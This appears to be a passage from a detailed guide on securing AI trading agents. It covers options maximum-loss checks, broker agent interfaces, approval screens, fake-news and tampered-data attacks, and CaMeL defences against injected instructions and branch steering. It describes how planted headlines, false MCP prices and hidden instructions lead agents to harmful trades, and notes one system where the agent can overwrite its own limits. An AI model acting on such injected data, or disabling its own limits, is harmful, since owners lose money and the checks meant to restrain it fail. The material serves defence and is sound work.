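An owner with one agent can look for such problems with a smaller test. The parent already saves its snapshots, so the owner can rerun the agent on an old snapshot with the same facts in a different order. An effect as large as the one from the fee sentence would show up in about 20 runs of each version. If the agent buys in one version and sells in the other, its decision depends on the order of the facts.

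Coin names also affected the agents' choices. In a separate study that Barton and colleagues cite, researchers rebuilt trading situations and swapped the coins' names. Across 18,560 model calls, models chose coins named after animals more often than others, even when they cited market data in their explanations. A parent can remove this influence by replacing each name with a neutral code. That would be harder for shares, because an agent needs the company's name to make sense of the news.

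### Three weeks with real money

The operators kept the model, the prompt template and the checks fixed during the contest, so its results show how the final version behaved. The results don't include new rates for invented rules or fee-led observations, and the pre-launch improvements were not measured in live trading.

The owners' settings had the intended effects. Agents on the lowest activity setting traded in 2.8% of cycles, and those on the highest in 16.8%. The size setting raised the typical purchase from about 2% of the available ETH to about 95%. At the highest size setting, only the owner's hard cap would prevent an agent from putting almost everything into one coin.

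Using the same model and data for every agent led many of them to make the same trade at once. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a coin called FEET within one hour, although the agents had no way to communicate. Each purchase was within its own vault's limits, but no limit applied to the vaults' combined purchases.

Owners who gave exit conditions or changed specific settings were 4.2 times as likely to finish with a profit as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. The operators didn't assign these instructions at random, and people who write precise instructions may also know more about trading or watch their agents more closely. Still, a program can check whether an agent followed an instruction such as "sell if the coin falls 20%", but not one such as "pick winners".

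The most successful active group was the 87 owners who used the settings and written strategies but never the chat. Of that group, 41% finished with a profit after fees. Because the group was small, the true rate for similar owners could plausibly be from about 31% to 51%. Most owners in every active group finished without a profit.

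## Brokers' agent interfaces: limits, human approval and the worst possible loss

The operators of Prediction Arena and DX Terminal Pro wrote their own parent systems, but most owners will connect an existing agent to their broker's interface, usually an MCP server. The broker's checks then become the outer boundary. *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that at least ten retail brokers and platform vendors connected agents to live accounts between January and June 2026. In September, Robinhood began offering its own agents to millions of customers, who can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*).

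Many of these interfaces also accept orders for options. An agent that buys shares with cash can lose only what it spends, but some options positions can lose many times the amount shown on the order, and a few have no maximum loss.

### How an option can lose more than it costs

A US put option gives its holder the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price, the strike, on or before an expiry date. A call option gives the right to buy them. The option's buyer pays a premium and can't lose more than that. The seller keeps the premium but has to trade at the strike if the holder demands it, however far the share price has moved.

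Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, give the example of an agent that opens a put spread by selling one put with a strike of $100 and buying another with a strike of $95. The agent receives a net premium of $1 per share, or $100 in total. If the share falls to $80, the agent has to buy 100 shares at $100 but can sell them at $95. It loses $500 on the shares but keeps the $100 premium, so it is down $400, and a deeper fall doesn't increase that loss.

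If the agent leaves out the second put, it has to buy at $100 whatever the shares are worth, and it can lose $9,900.

| Share price at expiry | With both puts | With only the put it sold |
|---|---|---|
| $105 | $100 gain | $100 gain |
| $97 | $200 loss | $200 loss |
| $95 | $400 loss | $400 loss |
| $80 | $400 loss | $1,900 loss |
| $0 | $400 loss | $9,900 loss |

Both positions are bets that the share won't fall much, so a check on the direction of the trade wouldn't distinguish them. An agent can also give a plausible reason for leaving out the protective put, because the put costs money and usually expires worthless.

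The example keeps the premium at $1 in both cases, but in practice the agent would collect more without buying the second put. If the first put sold for $3 and the second cost $2, the more dangerous order, which leaves out the second put, would collect a premium of $3 instead of $1 and have a maximum loss of $9,700.

Selling calls can be worse, because a share price has no upper limit and so the loss on an uncovered call has none either. A call is uncovered if the seller has neither the shares nor another option to meet the obligation. Wang and Saxena cite a fund that sold uncovered natural-gas options. After prices jumped 18% in 2018, the fund told about 290 clients that their balances were gone and that they might owe their broker more money.

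### Limiting the possible loss instead of the order's size

The XMPL gate multiplies quantity by price. If its owner allowed options without changing that calculation, one uncovered put at $3 per share would count as a $300 order, and the $10,000 cap would allow 33 of them. If the company failed, those puts would lose $320,100 in a $100,000 account. A cap on the number of contracts would do no better, since the spread contains two contracts and the uncovered put only one.

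A maximum-loss check works out what the position could lose at expiry. For options that expire on the same day:

profit at expiry = premium received + 100 × Σ qᵢ × vᵢ(S)

Here S is the share price at expiry and qᵢ is the number of contracts of option *i*, positive if the agent bought them and negative if it sold them. The option's value per share at expiry, vᵢ(S), is the strike minus S for a put, or S minus the strike for a call, or zero if that difference is negative.

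The profit changes in a straight line between strikes, so the parent only has to calculate it at a price of zero and at each strike. It then checks whether the account has sold more calls than its bought calls and shares can cover, in which case the loss has no maximum. For the spread at a price of zero, the formula gives $100 + 100 × (−100 + 95) = −$400. Without the second put, it gives $100 − $10,000 = −$9,900. A gate with a $500 limit would accept the first order and refuse the second.

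The calculation has to cover everything the account would hold after the order. An agent that owns the spread could sell the $95 put, which would raise the maximum loss from $400 to nearly $9,900. Zhang and Li's exemption for orders that close an option position would allow that sale. A parent that handles spreads should therefore exempt a closing order only if it doesn't raise the maximum loss.

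A spread can also lose its protection if only one of its two orders fills. Wang and Saxena recommend calculating the possible loss on each option as well as on the whole order. Taken literally, their advice would block nearly every spread, because the sold option by itself would usually exceed the loss limit. A better remedy is to send both options to the broker as a single order. One hackathon project in their study, *alpaca-options-agent*, does this.

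The maximum loss of $400 holds only until the spread expires. Suppose the share closes at $97 on expiry Friday. The holder of the $100 put exercises it, so the account must buy 100 shares for $10,000, while the $95 put expires worthless. If the share opens at $80 on Monday, the account is down $1,900. The parent can prevent this by closing the spread before it expires. None of the systems in the study enforces full rules for such cases outside the model.

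### How the study scored 26 systems

Wang and Saxena searched GitHub, a site where developers publish code, and found 765 candidate projects. They read those that passed a keyword filter and counted 215 as AI options agents. Of these, 129 appeared in the two weeks around a programming contest that required every entry to trade options and had Alpaca as its lead partner. Most of the 215 seem to have few users, and 161 had no stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark.

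The researchers scored 26 systems in detail. These were all eight broker interfaces and both academic systems they found, seven open-source projects with at least 20 stars, and nine lesser-known projects chosen for their varied designs. Because of how the last group was chosen, the totals are a poor guide to how common each weakness is.

They checked each system for 18 safeguards and gave full credit only for those enforced outside the model. A safeguard got partial credit if it was optional, if it relied on the model following an instruction, or if the agent could switch it off. In OpenProphet, for example, the agent can overwrite all the limits with a single call.

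| Group | Systems | Can place orders | Can trade with no mandatory human step | Enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model | Can reach unbounded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker interfaces | 8 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Open source, 20 or more stars | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Other open source | 9 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Academic | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 22 | 17 | 10 | 13 |

"Pre-trade limit" here includes mandatory approval by a person. Wang and Saxena write that four of the 13 systems with unbounded loss cap the size of orders, but for three of the four (Interactive Brokers, TradeStation and an agent for the exchange Deribit), the control they describe is human approval. Only the fourth, tastytrade's interface, has a numerical cap.

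Four of the 26 systems, including the interfaces of Alpaca and Robinhood, enforce a maximum loss before a trade. None of the 26 fully checks, outside the model, that the news and prices the model receives are genuine.

Three broker interfaces, from OKX, Public and Webull, allow uncovered options without requiring approval or setting any pre-trade limit outside the model. Webull's server contains code to limit the quantity and value of orders, but neither of its checks on option orders uses that code, like the unenforced rule in *Broker Rails*. These scores describe only the agent interface. A US broker's orders must still pass the credit checks required by the market access rule.

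The two best-protected projects each enforce eight safeguards outside the model, but one has no stars and the other has three. No broker interface enforces more than three safeguards. Wang and Saxena conclude that the least protective designs have been adopted most. That is true within their sample, but they chose the lesser-known projects partly for unusual designs, such as agents that can only veto a trade, and did not score 201 eligible projects.

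The scores come from public documents and code as they stood on one date, so a safeguard that a broker uses but doesn't document counts as missing, and a documented one counts as present even if a user has switched it off. One person scored the first 13 systems, and a language model helped score the other 13 and recheck some of those scores. The researchers didn't measure whether a second person would agree. It is easy to verify whether an interface has a tool for placing orders, but deciding between full and partial credit takes judgement.

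The phrase "can reach unbounded loss" also describes the most permissive documented setup. A customer without permission to trade uncovered options can't lose money on them. Wang and Saxena found no public report of an actual loss by an autonomous options agent.

### What five brokers allow

US brokers assess customers before letting them trade options and approve each customer for certain strategies. An agent often inherits its owner's approval, even though assessing the owner's experience tells the broker nothing about the software. Wang and Saxena propose a separate approval level for agents that excludes uncovered options, which would remove the unbounded loss from six of the eight interfaces. An owner can get much the same protection by giving the agent an account that is not approved for uncovered options.

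**Robinhood** makes agents trade in a separate account, which limits losses because the agent can reach only the money the owner deposits there, according to the company's launch announcement (Robinhood, 2026). The separate account does little for confidentiality, because a connected agent can read all of the customer's accounts, including account numbers, positions and order history, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*.

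A separate account limits the owner's losses only if the agent can't lose more than the account holds. If an agent with $5,000 sold an uncovered call, the owner could owe the broker money. Wang and Saxena report that Robinhood prevents this by not offering agents uncovered options or borrowing. They also found that Robinhood's support article mentions only buying options, while the order tool describes spreads and some option sales.

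Approval is optional, and an agent can trade without confirmation if its owner has told it not to ask. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* says that approvals are on by default for the company's own agents. Finder reports that approvals for outside agents are still rolling out.

**tastytrade** requires a dry run before each order. The dry run returns a token that works once, within 60 seconds, and only for the same order, according to tastytrade's *MCP Server*. This stops an agent from testing an order for one share and then submitting one for a thousand. It doesn't stop an agent from testing and submitting the same bad order, because the agent can request and use the token without a person's approval. Inskip (2026) makes the same point in *Best Brokers for AI Trading Agents in 2026*.

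In its announcement, the company says the owner "must confirm every trade", but its developer documentation allows unattended trading at the customer's own responsibility. The documentation is the better guide for owners because it describes what the software permits.

The server also limits an order's effect on buying power, the money available for new positions, to $50,000 by default. This effect reflects risk better than the premium does, but the possible loss can still be far larger than the limit. If the broker set aside $2,000 for each uncovered put in the example, one order could include 25 of them and lose $247,500. tastytrade suggests asking the AI for a spread with "$300 max risk", but that is an instruction in a prompt, and the server's listed checks don't include a maximum loss.

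This server runs on the owner's computer, and the usual setup puts the account credentials in the AI program's settings. An agent that can read those settings could use the credentials to contact the broker directly, bypassing the dry run and the cap. The owner of a sealed agent should therefore run the server inside the parent.

**Alpaca** has no approval step for option orders, but it rejects uncovered options for every customer, according to Wang and Saxena. The ban rules out unlimited losses, but an agent can still be led to drop the protective half of a spread if the account holds enough cash, contrary to their conclusion. If the account in their example held $10,000 in cash, it could pay for the shares, so the remaining put would be cash-secured. Alpaca allows such puts, and the maximum loss would rise from $400 to $9,900. To prevent that, the owner also needs a maximum-loss limit.

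**Interactive Brokers** required approval of every order when the researchers scored it. In August the company still promised on its website that "Instructions never become orders automatically". On October 21 it introduced autonomous trading (Interactive Brokers, 2026), so the study's description is out of date.

Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* describes two modes now available to customers. In the standard mode, the AI drafts orders and the customer submits them. In the autonomous mode, the agent trades without approval in an "AI Partition", a separate section of the account that the customer funds with cash. The partition limits the damage the agent can do by excluding margin (borrowing from the broker) and short selling. This should also rule out uncovered calls, though the terms don't mention them.

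To qualify, a customer must either take a 12-question test or complete at least ten approved AI trades over two weeks. Ten approvals show that the customer has used the system, but they don't show that the customer read the orders or that the agent trades well.

The company warns that revoking the agent's access doesn't cancel its pending orders, so the owner has to cancel those separately. It also warns that linking an AI provider, including a browser-based agent, gives it "full control of your account, without any controls or limits". This makes sense for an agent that operates the broker's website through the owner's login, because that agent bypasses the official interface. If the warning refers to agents that use the interface, it seems to contradict the partition's restrictions.

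**TradeStation** says that no trade goes through without the customer's explicit approval. Its institutional service also logs every action and lets customers set permissions for each tool. The agent keeps the account's existing trading permissions, which can include uncovered options.

It is less clear where the approval takes place. TradeStation's *MCP Brings AI to Brokerage Accounts* (2026) explains that Claude asks for permission the first time it uses each tool, and the customer can answer "once" or "always". If this prompt were the only order confirmation, answering "always" would remove it for later orders. A customer can check this on a simulated account.

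| Interface | Approval of each order | Uncovered options | Largest possible loss on options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | Optional | No | The money in the agent's account |
| tastytrade | Optional | If the account permits them | No limit |
| Alpaca | None | No | The cash or shares behind the position |
| Interactive Brokers, standard | Required | If the account permits them | No limit |
| Interactive Brokers, autonomous | None | Apparently not | The cash in the partition |
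| TradeStation | Required | If the account permits them | No limit |

The interfaces that require approval place no limit of their own on the loss, so the owner's protection depends on noticing a dangerous order.

### What an approver can see

A request to sell one put and collect $300 looks routine to an approver, who may not remember that the original plan also included buying a second put. Without that purchase, the order brings in a larger premium, which makes it more attractive. Wang and Saxena observe that human review limits how often an agent acts but doesn't cap the loss on a single order.

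A useful approval screen would therefore show how the order changes the account. If the agent wants to sell the protective put, the most important line is "maximum loss: $400 now, about $9,900 afterwards". The screen should also list every option in the resulting position, the expiry date and the cash needed if the holder exercises the remaining short put. All of this should appear beside the live price that Zhang and Li already display.

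The parent or the broker should calculate these figures, because the model may get them wrong. In an example from TradeStation, Claude proposes a trade in four Nvidia options centred on a price of $185. It gives a maximum profit of $488, a maximum loss of $262 and a break-even range of $180.12 to $189.44. The profit and loss figures agree with each other, but the upper end of the range should be $189.88, which is $185 plus the $4.88 premium. The error is only 44 cents, and either Claude or the article could have introduced it. Few customers would check the arithmetic, so a larger error in the maximum loss could go unnoticed just as easily.

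Some risks are hard to judge even from correct figures. An option's price depends partly on implied volatility, which reflects how much traders expect the share to move. Wang and Saxena calculate that if a 30-day call is bought at 80% implied volatility before a company announcement and volatility then falls to 25%, the buyer loses money unless the share rises by more than 8.7%. An approver who correctly expects a 5% rise could therefore approve the order and lose money. The approval screen could show this break-even point instead of a volatility figure that most people can't interpret.

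Each approval should also apply to one exact order, and Wang and Saxena recommend tying it to a fingerprint of that order. In Interactive Brokers' standard mode, the agent has no access to the approval step because customers review orders in the broker's own app. *schwab-mcp*, an unofficial connection to Charles Schwab, sends approval requests through the chat service Discord, but whoever starts the program can turn them off with the "jesus-take-the-wheel" flag.

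### How often an owner can be asked

The most active model in Prediction Arena made about 16 trades a day. An owner who spent 30 seconds reviewing each one would need only about eight minutes a day. Being available whenever an order arrives is harder, and an owner who has approved 15 sensible orders may barely read the next one.

A customer raised a related complaint in the comments on *Talk to Your Portfolio* (Praissman, 2026), an article by an Interactive Brokers employee. The customer was using Claude to set up a portfolio of 42 stocks and wanted one button to submit all the orders. This is a single anecdote, but the request is reasonable. The owner could learn more from one screen showing the total cost, the largest holding and the combined maximum loss than from 42 separate tickets. The approval would have to cover only that exact list of orders, so that the agent couldn't add one later.

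Waiting for an answer also costs more with options than with shares, especially near expiry. Contracts that expire the same day made up a record 66.2% of trading in S&P 500 index options in July 2026, according to figures that Wang and Saxena cite. If a share trades at $50 with 30% annual volatility, a call with a $50 strike and three hours left is worth about 26 cents per share, by a standard approximation. A typical five-minute move in the share changes the call's value by about 5 cents, or a fifth.

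An owner can reduce the number of approval requests by basing them on the possible loss. The parent might automatically submit spreads that can lose up to $500, request approval for those that can lose up to $1,000, and reject anything larger, with a separate cap on the combined loss. It would then reject the $9,900 put without relying on a tired owner to spot it.

Some people who work with these tools still don't let them trade. Praissman praised Claude's analysis in June but had not used it to send orders to a live account. One reader asked whether an owner could give an AI access to account data and news without ever letting it trade. tastytrade's server has a read-only setting that does this, and ATL's default configuration runs every step except sending orders. Another reader asked whether Interactive Brokers allowed automatic trades through Claude, and the company announced them four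 months later.

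## False news and false account data: harm that passes a sound boundary

A sealed agent gets the price of XMPL, news about the company and the number of shares in the account only from the parent, so an order can pass a maximum-loss check and still be based on false information.

Suppose someone buys XMPL at $48.00 and then plants a story about a large new contract. The price rises to $50.10, and the agent buys its 199 shares at that price. When the company denies the story, the price returns to $48.00 and the owner has lost about $418. The agent's order was lawful, affordable and within the 10% cap.

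### Controls missing from published designs

Wang and Saxena looked for defences against this kind of harm in academic trading agents, using their FARSIGHT rating scheme. Of 127 papers, they kept the 15 that described a working design in enough detail. Fourteen of the 15 designs read news, but none both records where a news item came from and requires a second source before the agent acts on it. None of the designs describes a way to halt trading without first waiting for a model to respond. In TradingAgents, the most popular of them, that wait is more than four minutes.

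A paper may leave out a control that the software has, so Wang and Saxena also examined the seven designs with published code. None of the seven enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but its code contains neither. In ContestTrade, one tool takes Python code from the model's reply and runs it directly on the user's machine, so a planted headline could lead to harmful code running there, which could do much more damage than a bad trade.

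None of the seven releases can send an order to a broker, so the missing limits are harmless until somebody connects a release to an account. A language model did much of the code review and had already seen the papers' ratings, which may have influenced it.

### Three models and a fake headline

Wang and Saxena tested how three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) react to false news. They gave each model a position of 300 shares and asked for a single order to buy, sell or hold. Half of the cases included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case with the report, and Luna sold in 77% of them. Each sale covered all or nearly all of the shares.

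The models also received four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold everything on a fake press release like the one that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes in 2000. But Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about a false tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account in 2013 and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023, usually replying that the news needed confirmation.

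Gemini's caution seems to have come from memory of the 2013 hoax. The Associated Press tweet mentioned Barack Obama by name, and Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions, often identifying the tweet as the hoax. When the researchers changed the name to "the President", it sold in 96%. A model that recognizes old hoaxes therefore gives its owner little protection against a new one.

The models in this test had no way to check anything. A parent could offer a tool that checks claims against the company's filings or the exchange's notices, so that an agent with doubts like Luna's could act on those doubts.

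### When many agents react alike

One agent that sells 300 shares hardly moves a price, but hundreds that read the same headline might. Even agents that can't communicate may trade together, as many did in DX Terminal Pro. Wang and Saxena built a simulated market to measure the effect on prices.

The market trades one stock for an hour, and each share is always worth $100. Orders and a little random noise move the price each second. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100. If others steadily sell 200 shares a second, the price therefore has to fall by about $2.50 before the value traders buy as fast as the others sell. When the market is volatile, orders move the price up to five times as much.

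Each simulated agent holds 300 shares and makes a decision every four minutes, using the probabilities measured for one of the three models. An agent that sells does so in a single order. The agents take their turns at different moments within the four minutes.

A fake headline lowered the price by just 0.1% when there were no agents in the market, but with 400 agents it caused a crash in every run, whichever model they used. The headline reached about 93% of the agents. Wang and Saxena define a crash as a fall of at least 5%, and the average low was about 9.6% below the share's value. By the same arithmetic as before, the agents' sales of about 467 shares a second would push the price down by almost $6. The rest of the fall probably came from large orders arriving close together while the market was volatile.

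The agents could also do damage without an attacker. In another test, a large seller outside the group caused a 9.2% fall, about the size of the US flash crash of 2010. With 400 agents following DeepSeek's decisions, the fall reached 17.3%, because DeepSeek often sells when the price has dropped and its position is losing money. With Gemini's agents, the fall was only 10.8%, and Luna's had no effect because Luna doesn't trade on price changes alone. When the DeepSeek agents decided more often, once every minute, the fall reached 35.9%.

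The number of agents needed to cause a crash depends heavily on the assumptions. The simulated share is thinly traded, and every agent owns it. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents were enough to cause a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the agentic accounts Robinhood has reported, but those accounts hold many different shares. When each agent made decisions at its own interval, from one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 did so in 97%. The experiment shows that similar agents can cause a crash, but not how likely one is in a particular share.

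### Halts that need no model

US exchanges automatically pause trading after sudden price moves, under a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down. In the simulated version, the price can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes, and trading stops if it stays at that limit for 15 seconds. The pause never triggered in the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents sold over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

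Wang and Saxena then added three controls outside the model. The first freezes all new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. The second caps each position at 300 shares and stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position. The third lets an agent act on a headline only after a second source confirms it. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents. In the "moderate selling" column, an outside program sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes.

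| Control | Fake headline | Moderate selling | Large outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard loss and position limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The halt and the hard limits together prevented the headline crash and removed the extra fall in both of the other tests. Neither depends on detecting false information, since both respond only to prices and positions. The second-source rule worked perfectly against the headline but had no effect when agents sold because of the price. It also had to work for nearly all agents. When it failed for a random half of the 400 agents, the headline still crashed the market in 88% of runs.

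The loss limit stops an agent from trading but doesn't sell its shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced it with a stop-loss that sold the shares at a 3% loss, the price collapsed by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their thresholds.

The earlier advice to leave a protective stop with the broker still makes sense for an owner with 199 shares of a large company, because the sale is too small to start such a chain and the stop works even if the parent fails. But a company that runs thousands of agents shouldn't give them all the same stop level.

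In the simulation, a halt helped owners even after true bad news, when it could have trapped them in a falling share. When the share's value fell by 8%, agents without controls pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind those who held. However, the simulated market favours holding, because the price always returns to the share's true value, usually within minutes.

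The XMPL parent could use the same rule. By the earlier estimate, the share typically moves 0.10% in a minute, so the halt would trigger at three times that, 0.3% or about 15 cents. A price that moved at random would trigger it about once every two trading days, and real prices would do so more often. Each ten-minute halt would typically raise or lower the cost of a $9,970 purchase by about $30, which is a small amount for an owner who holds shares for weeks. The simulation applied the halt to every agent, so the parent's halt won't prevent a crash if other people's agents keep selling.

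### False positions and balances

An agent can also lose money because it is wrong about its own account. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested this on two kinds of trading agent. Their "procedural" agent follows fixed stages of analysis, decision and trading, while their "adaptive" agent chooses its own tools and steps. Each started with $5,000 and traded shares in about 100 large US companies over one month of historical prices, without fees.

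The researchers altered what the agents read about their holdings but not the true records. The false data always showed the procedural agent still holding certain shares, so it sold them repeatedly. Short selling was allowed, so these sales built up a large short position in a rising market. With the tampering, the agent's positions averaged almost 6.5 times its capital and it lost 61.02%, compared with a 0.91% gain without the tampering.

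The adaptive agent had the opposite problem. Its account data always showed a holding of zero in one stock, so it kept buying more. Its return rose from 7.81% to 9.83% because the stock went up. But it had taken much more risk than its account data showed, and the same error would have lost money in a falling market.

The XMPL gate would stop both errors from growing, because it applies the rule on sales and the 10% cap to its own figures. Its refusal should state the true holding, or the agent may keep trying.

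But the gate can't make the agent's other decisions sensible. An agent that has no record of its XMPL shares won't sell them when it should. The parent therefore has to include the positions, cash and open orders from its reconciled record in every snapshot, and that record should override the agent's notes. The agent can use its notes to recall why it bought a share, but never to determine how many it owns. The parent's record should also override a portfolio tool from another company, which may be faulty or compromised.

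An ordinary bug can have the same effect as the tampering. If the parent can't reach the broker and reports a holding of zero, the agent may buy the shares a second time. The parent should instead mark the holding as unknown in the snapshot and refuse purchases until it gets the figure from the broker.

Agents can also get their own holdings wrong without anyone altering their records. In a separate test, Yan and colleagues connected the adaptive agent to a fake MCP server that supplied false prices. The agent sold all its shares one day, then made no trades the next because it still counted nine Apple shares among its holdings.

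### Checking news, prices and figures

Source authentication establishes who sent a piece of data. The parent can accept news only from approved publishers over connections that prove their identity, which keeps out stories from an attacker's new website. This check would probably have let through all four hoaxes in the FARSIGHT test, because they came from senders that looked genuine, including a hacked news account, fake accounts with verification badges and a press-release service.

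A second source helps if it is independent. Ten newspapers that rewrite one agency report are one source, so the parent should trace each story to its origin. For a claim about a contract, it could wait for a statement from the city or a filing by the company. Waiting costs money when the news is true. In the earlier example, a story that justified a 0.5% higher price was worth half as much after five minutes, so about 0.13% would remain after ten minutes.

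A second price feed catches gross errors. The fake server in *TradeTrap* showed Microsoft at $200, a drop of 61%, and Apple at $100. The agent treated these prices as bargains and spent 78% of its cash. Yan and colleagues didn't test a second feed, but comparing the prices with the broker's own quotes would have exposed errors this large. Because the parent often can't determine which feed is wrong, it can refuse purchases when the two differ by more than a set amount.

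Comparing two price feeds can miss a false price if the difference is within the tolerance or if both vendors buy their data from the same supplier. A second feed also doesn't help if an attacker raises the real price of a thinly traded share by buying it, because every accurate feed will then report the higher price.

The parent can also recompute figures, such as volatility, instead of accepting them from an article. Wang and Saxena warn in their study of options agents that an agent may accept a stated volatility figure without calculating it from current option prices. For XMPL, the parent could divide the value of the new contract by the company's annual revenue. A $3 million contract is less than 1% of revenue for a company with $400 million a year, even if a headline makes it sound important. This calculation won't reveal that the contract doesn't exist.

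### CaMeL's separation of the plan from the data

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, deals with instructions hidden in data. A privileged model reads only the owner's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a complete program before any outside data arrives. A second, quarantined model extracts values from the data but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can check security policies before every tool call.

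A plan for buying XMPL might look like this:

```
news = read_news("XMPL")
won  = quarantined_model("Does this report a new contract?", news)
if won and current_price("XMPL") <= 50.10:
    propose_buy("XMPL", 199, 50.10)
```

An instruction hidden in the news can't make this program buy another share or transfer cash, because the program has no step that does either. But a false story about a contract can make `won` true, and the program then makes the planned purchase.

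Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where several agents work together. They planted instructions in the data of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Across five models, CaMeL cut the average success rate of these attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%, even with no security policies set.

The few attacks that still succeeded came through messages between agents. One agent put text from a web page into its request to another, which treated the text as a trusted instruction. The research and trading agents described earlier have the same weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues stopped these attacks by sending instructions and data separately. With the same fix, the trading agent's planner would see only a fixed request, such as "assess the attached report", and never the report itself.

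CaMeL makes agents less useful, though tests disagree on how much. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that agents using CaMeL perform about as well as unprotected agents on AgentDojo, a standard test of planted instructions. On a separate set of industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded but that it completed only 29.9% of ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's developers had adapted CaMeL's code for the test, which may have lowered its performance. Stronger models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL, and a trading agent with a few well-described tools should be easier to plan for than a general assistant.

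The separation protects less well against false values. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports tests of attacks that used text imitating the boundaries between data fields, so that the model read a false value as genuine. CaMeL without policies reduced the attacks' success rate only from 49.1% to 25.0%. Its strict mode, which also tracks how untrusted data influences the program's choices, reduced it to zero. But untrusted data influences almost every purchase by an agent that trades on news, so a strict policy would have to block most purchases or send them to the owner.

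Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this remaining weakness branch steering. An attacker can't add a step to the plan, but can use false observations to lead the agent to the most harmful step already in it. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, tried such attacks on agents that operate websites, and 87.8% succeeded against a version of CaMeL. They then limited what each branch of a plan may do, including the sites it can contact and the values it can submit. With these limits, no attack in their benchmark succeeded, and the agent kept 97% of its usefulness on ordinary tasks.

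Those limits work like an order gate that changes with the agent's reason for trading. The good-news branch of the XMPL plan could allow a purchase of 199 shares and nothing else. Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that the limits don't establish whether a branch's condition is true. When permission for an action depends on something their system can learn only from an untrusted source, the system asks the user, so the owner of the XMPL account would have to find out whether the contract exists.

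The owner's original request can also remove the protection. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a test in which the user told an agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner wrote a program that could carry out any instructions in the file, and without policy checks the attack succeeded. An owner who tells a trading agent to "follow this newsletter's recommendations" likewise lets the newsletter's author decide what the agent buys.

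### True statements that mislead

An attacker can mislead the agent with true statements alone. Suppose an article correctly reports that XMPL has won three contracts this year but leaves out the two larger ones it lost. The publisher is genuine, other newspapers confirm the three contracts, and the sums are right. The article contains no instruction for CaMeL to isolate. It passes every check so far, and the agent may still buy a share it would have avoided had it known about the lost contracts.

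Wang and Saxena include such accurate but selective text in their threat model for options agents. An article might truthfully say that the protective half of a spread reduced profits in most months but omit the month when it prevented a ruinous loss. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's objection about context applies here too, because separating data from instructions doesn't detect such text.

The parent can make this harder by deciding in advance what the agent must read. Before any purchase based on good news, it could supply the company's latest filing, its total orders compared with a year earlier, and recent reports about its competitors. In the XMPL case, the total would show that orders had fallen despite the three new contracts. Whoever chooses this list can also leave out something important, and nobody can list every relevant fact. None of the research here tested such a list.

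The owner can still limit how much money depends on a single story. For example, lowering the cap on purchases based on recent news from 10% of the account to 2% would reduce the $418 loss to about $82. The cap should apply to the combined total of all purchases based on the same story. Otherwise, an agent could buy shares in five suppliers of the same pump and put the full 10% at risk again.
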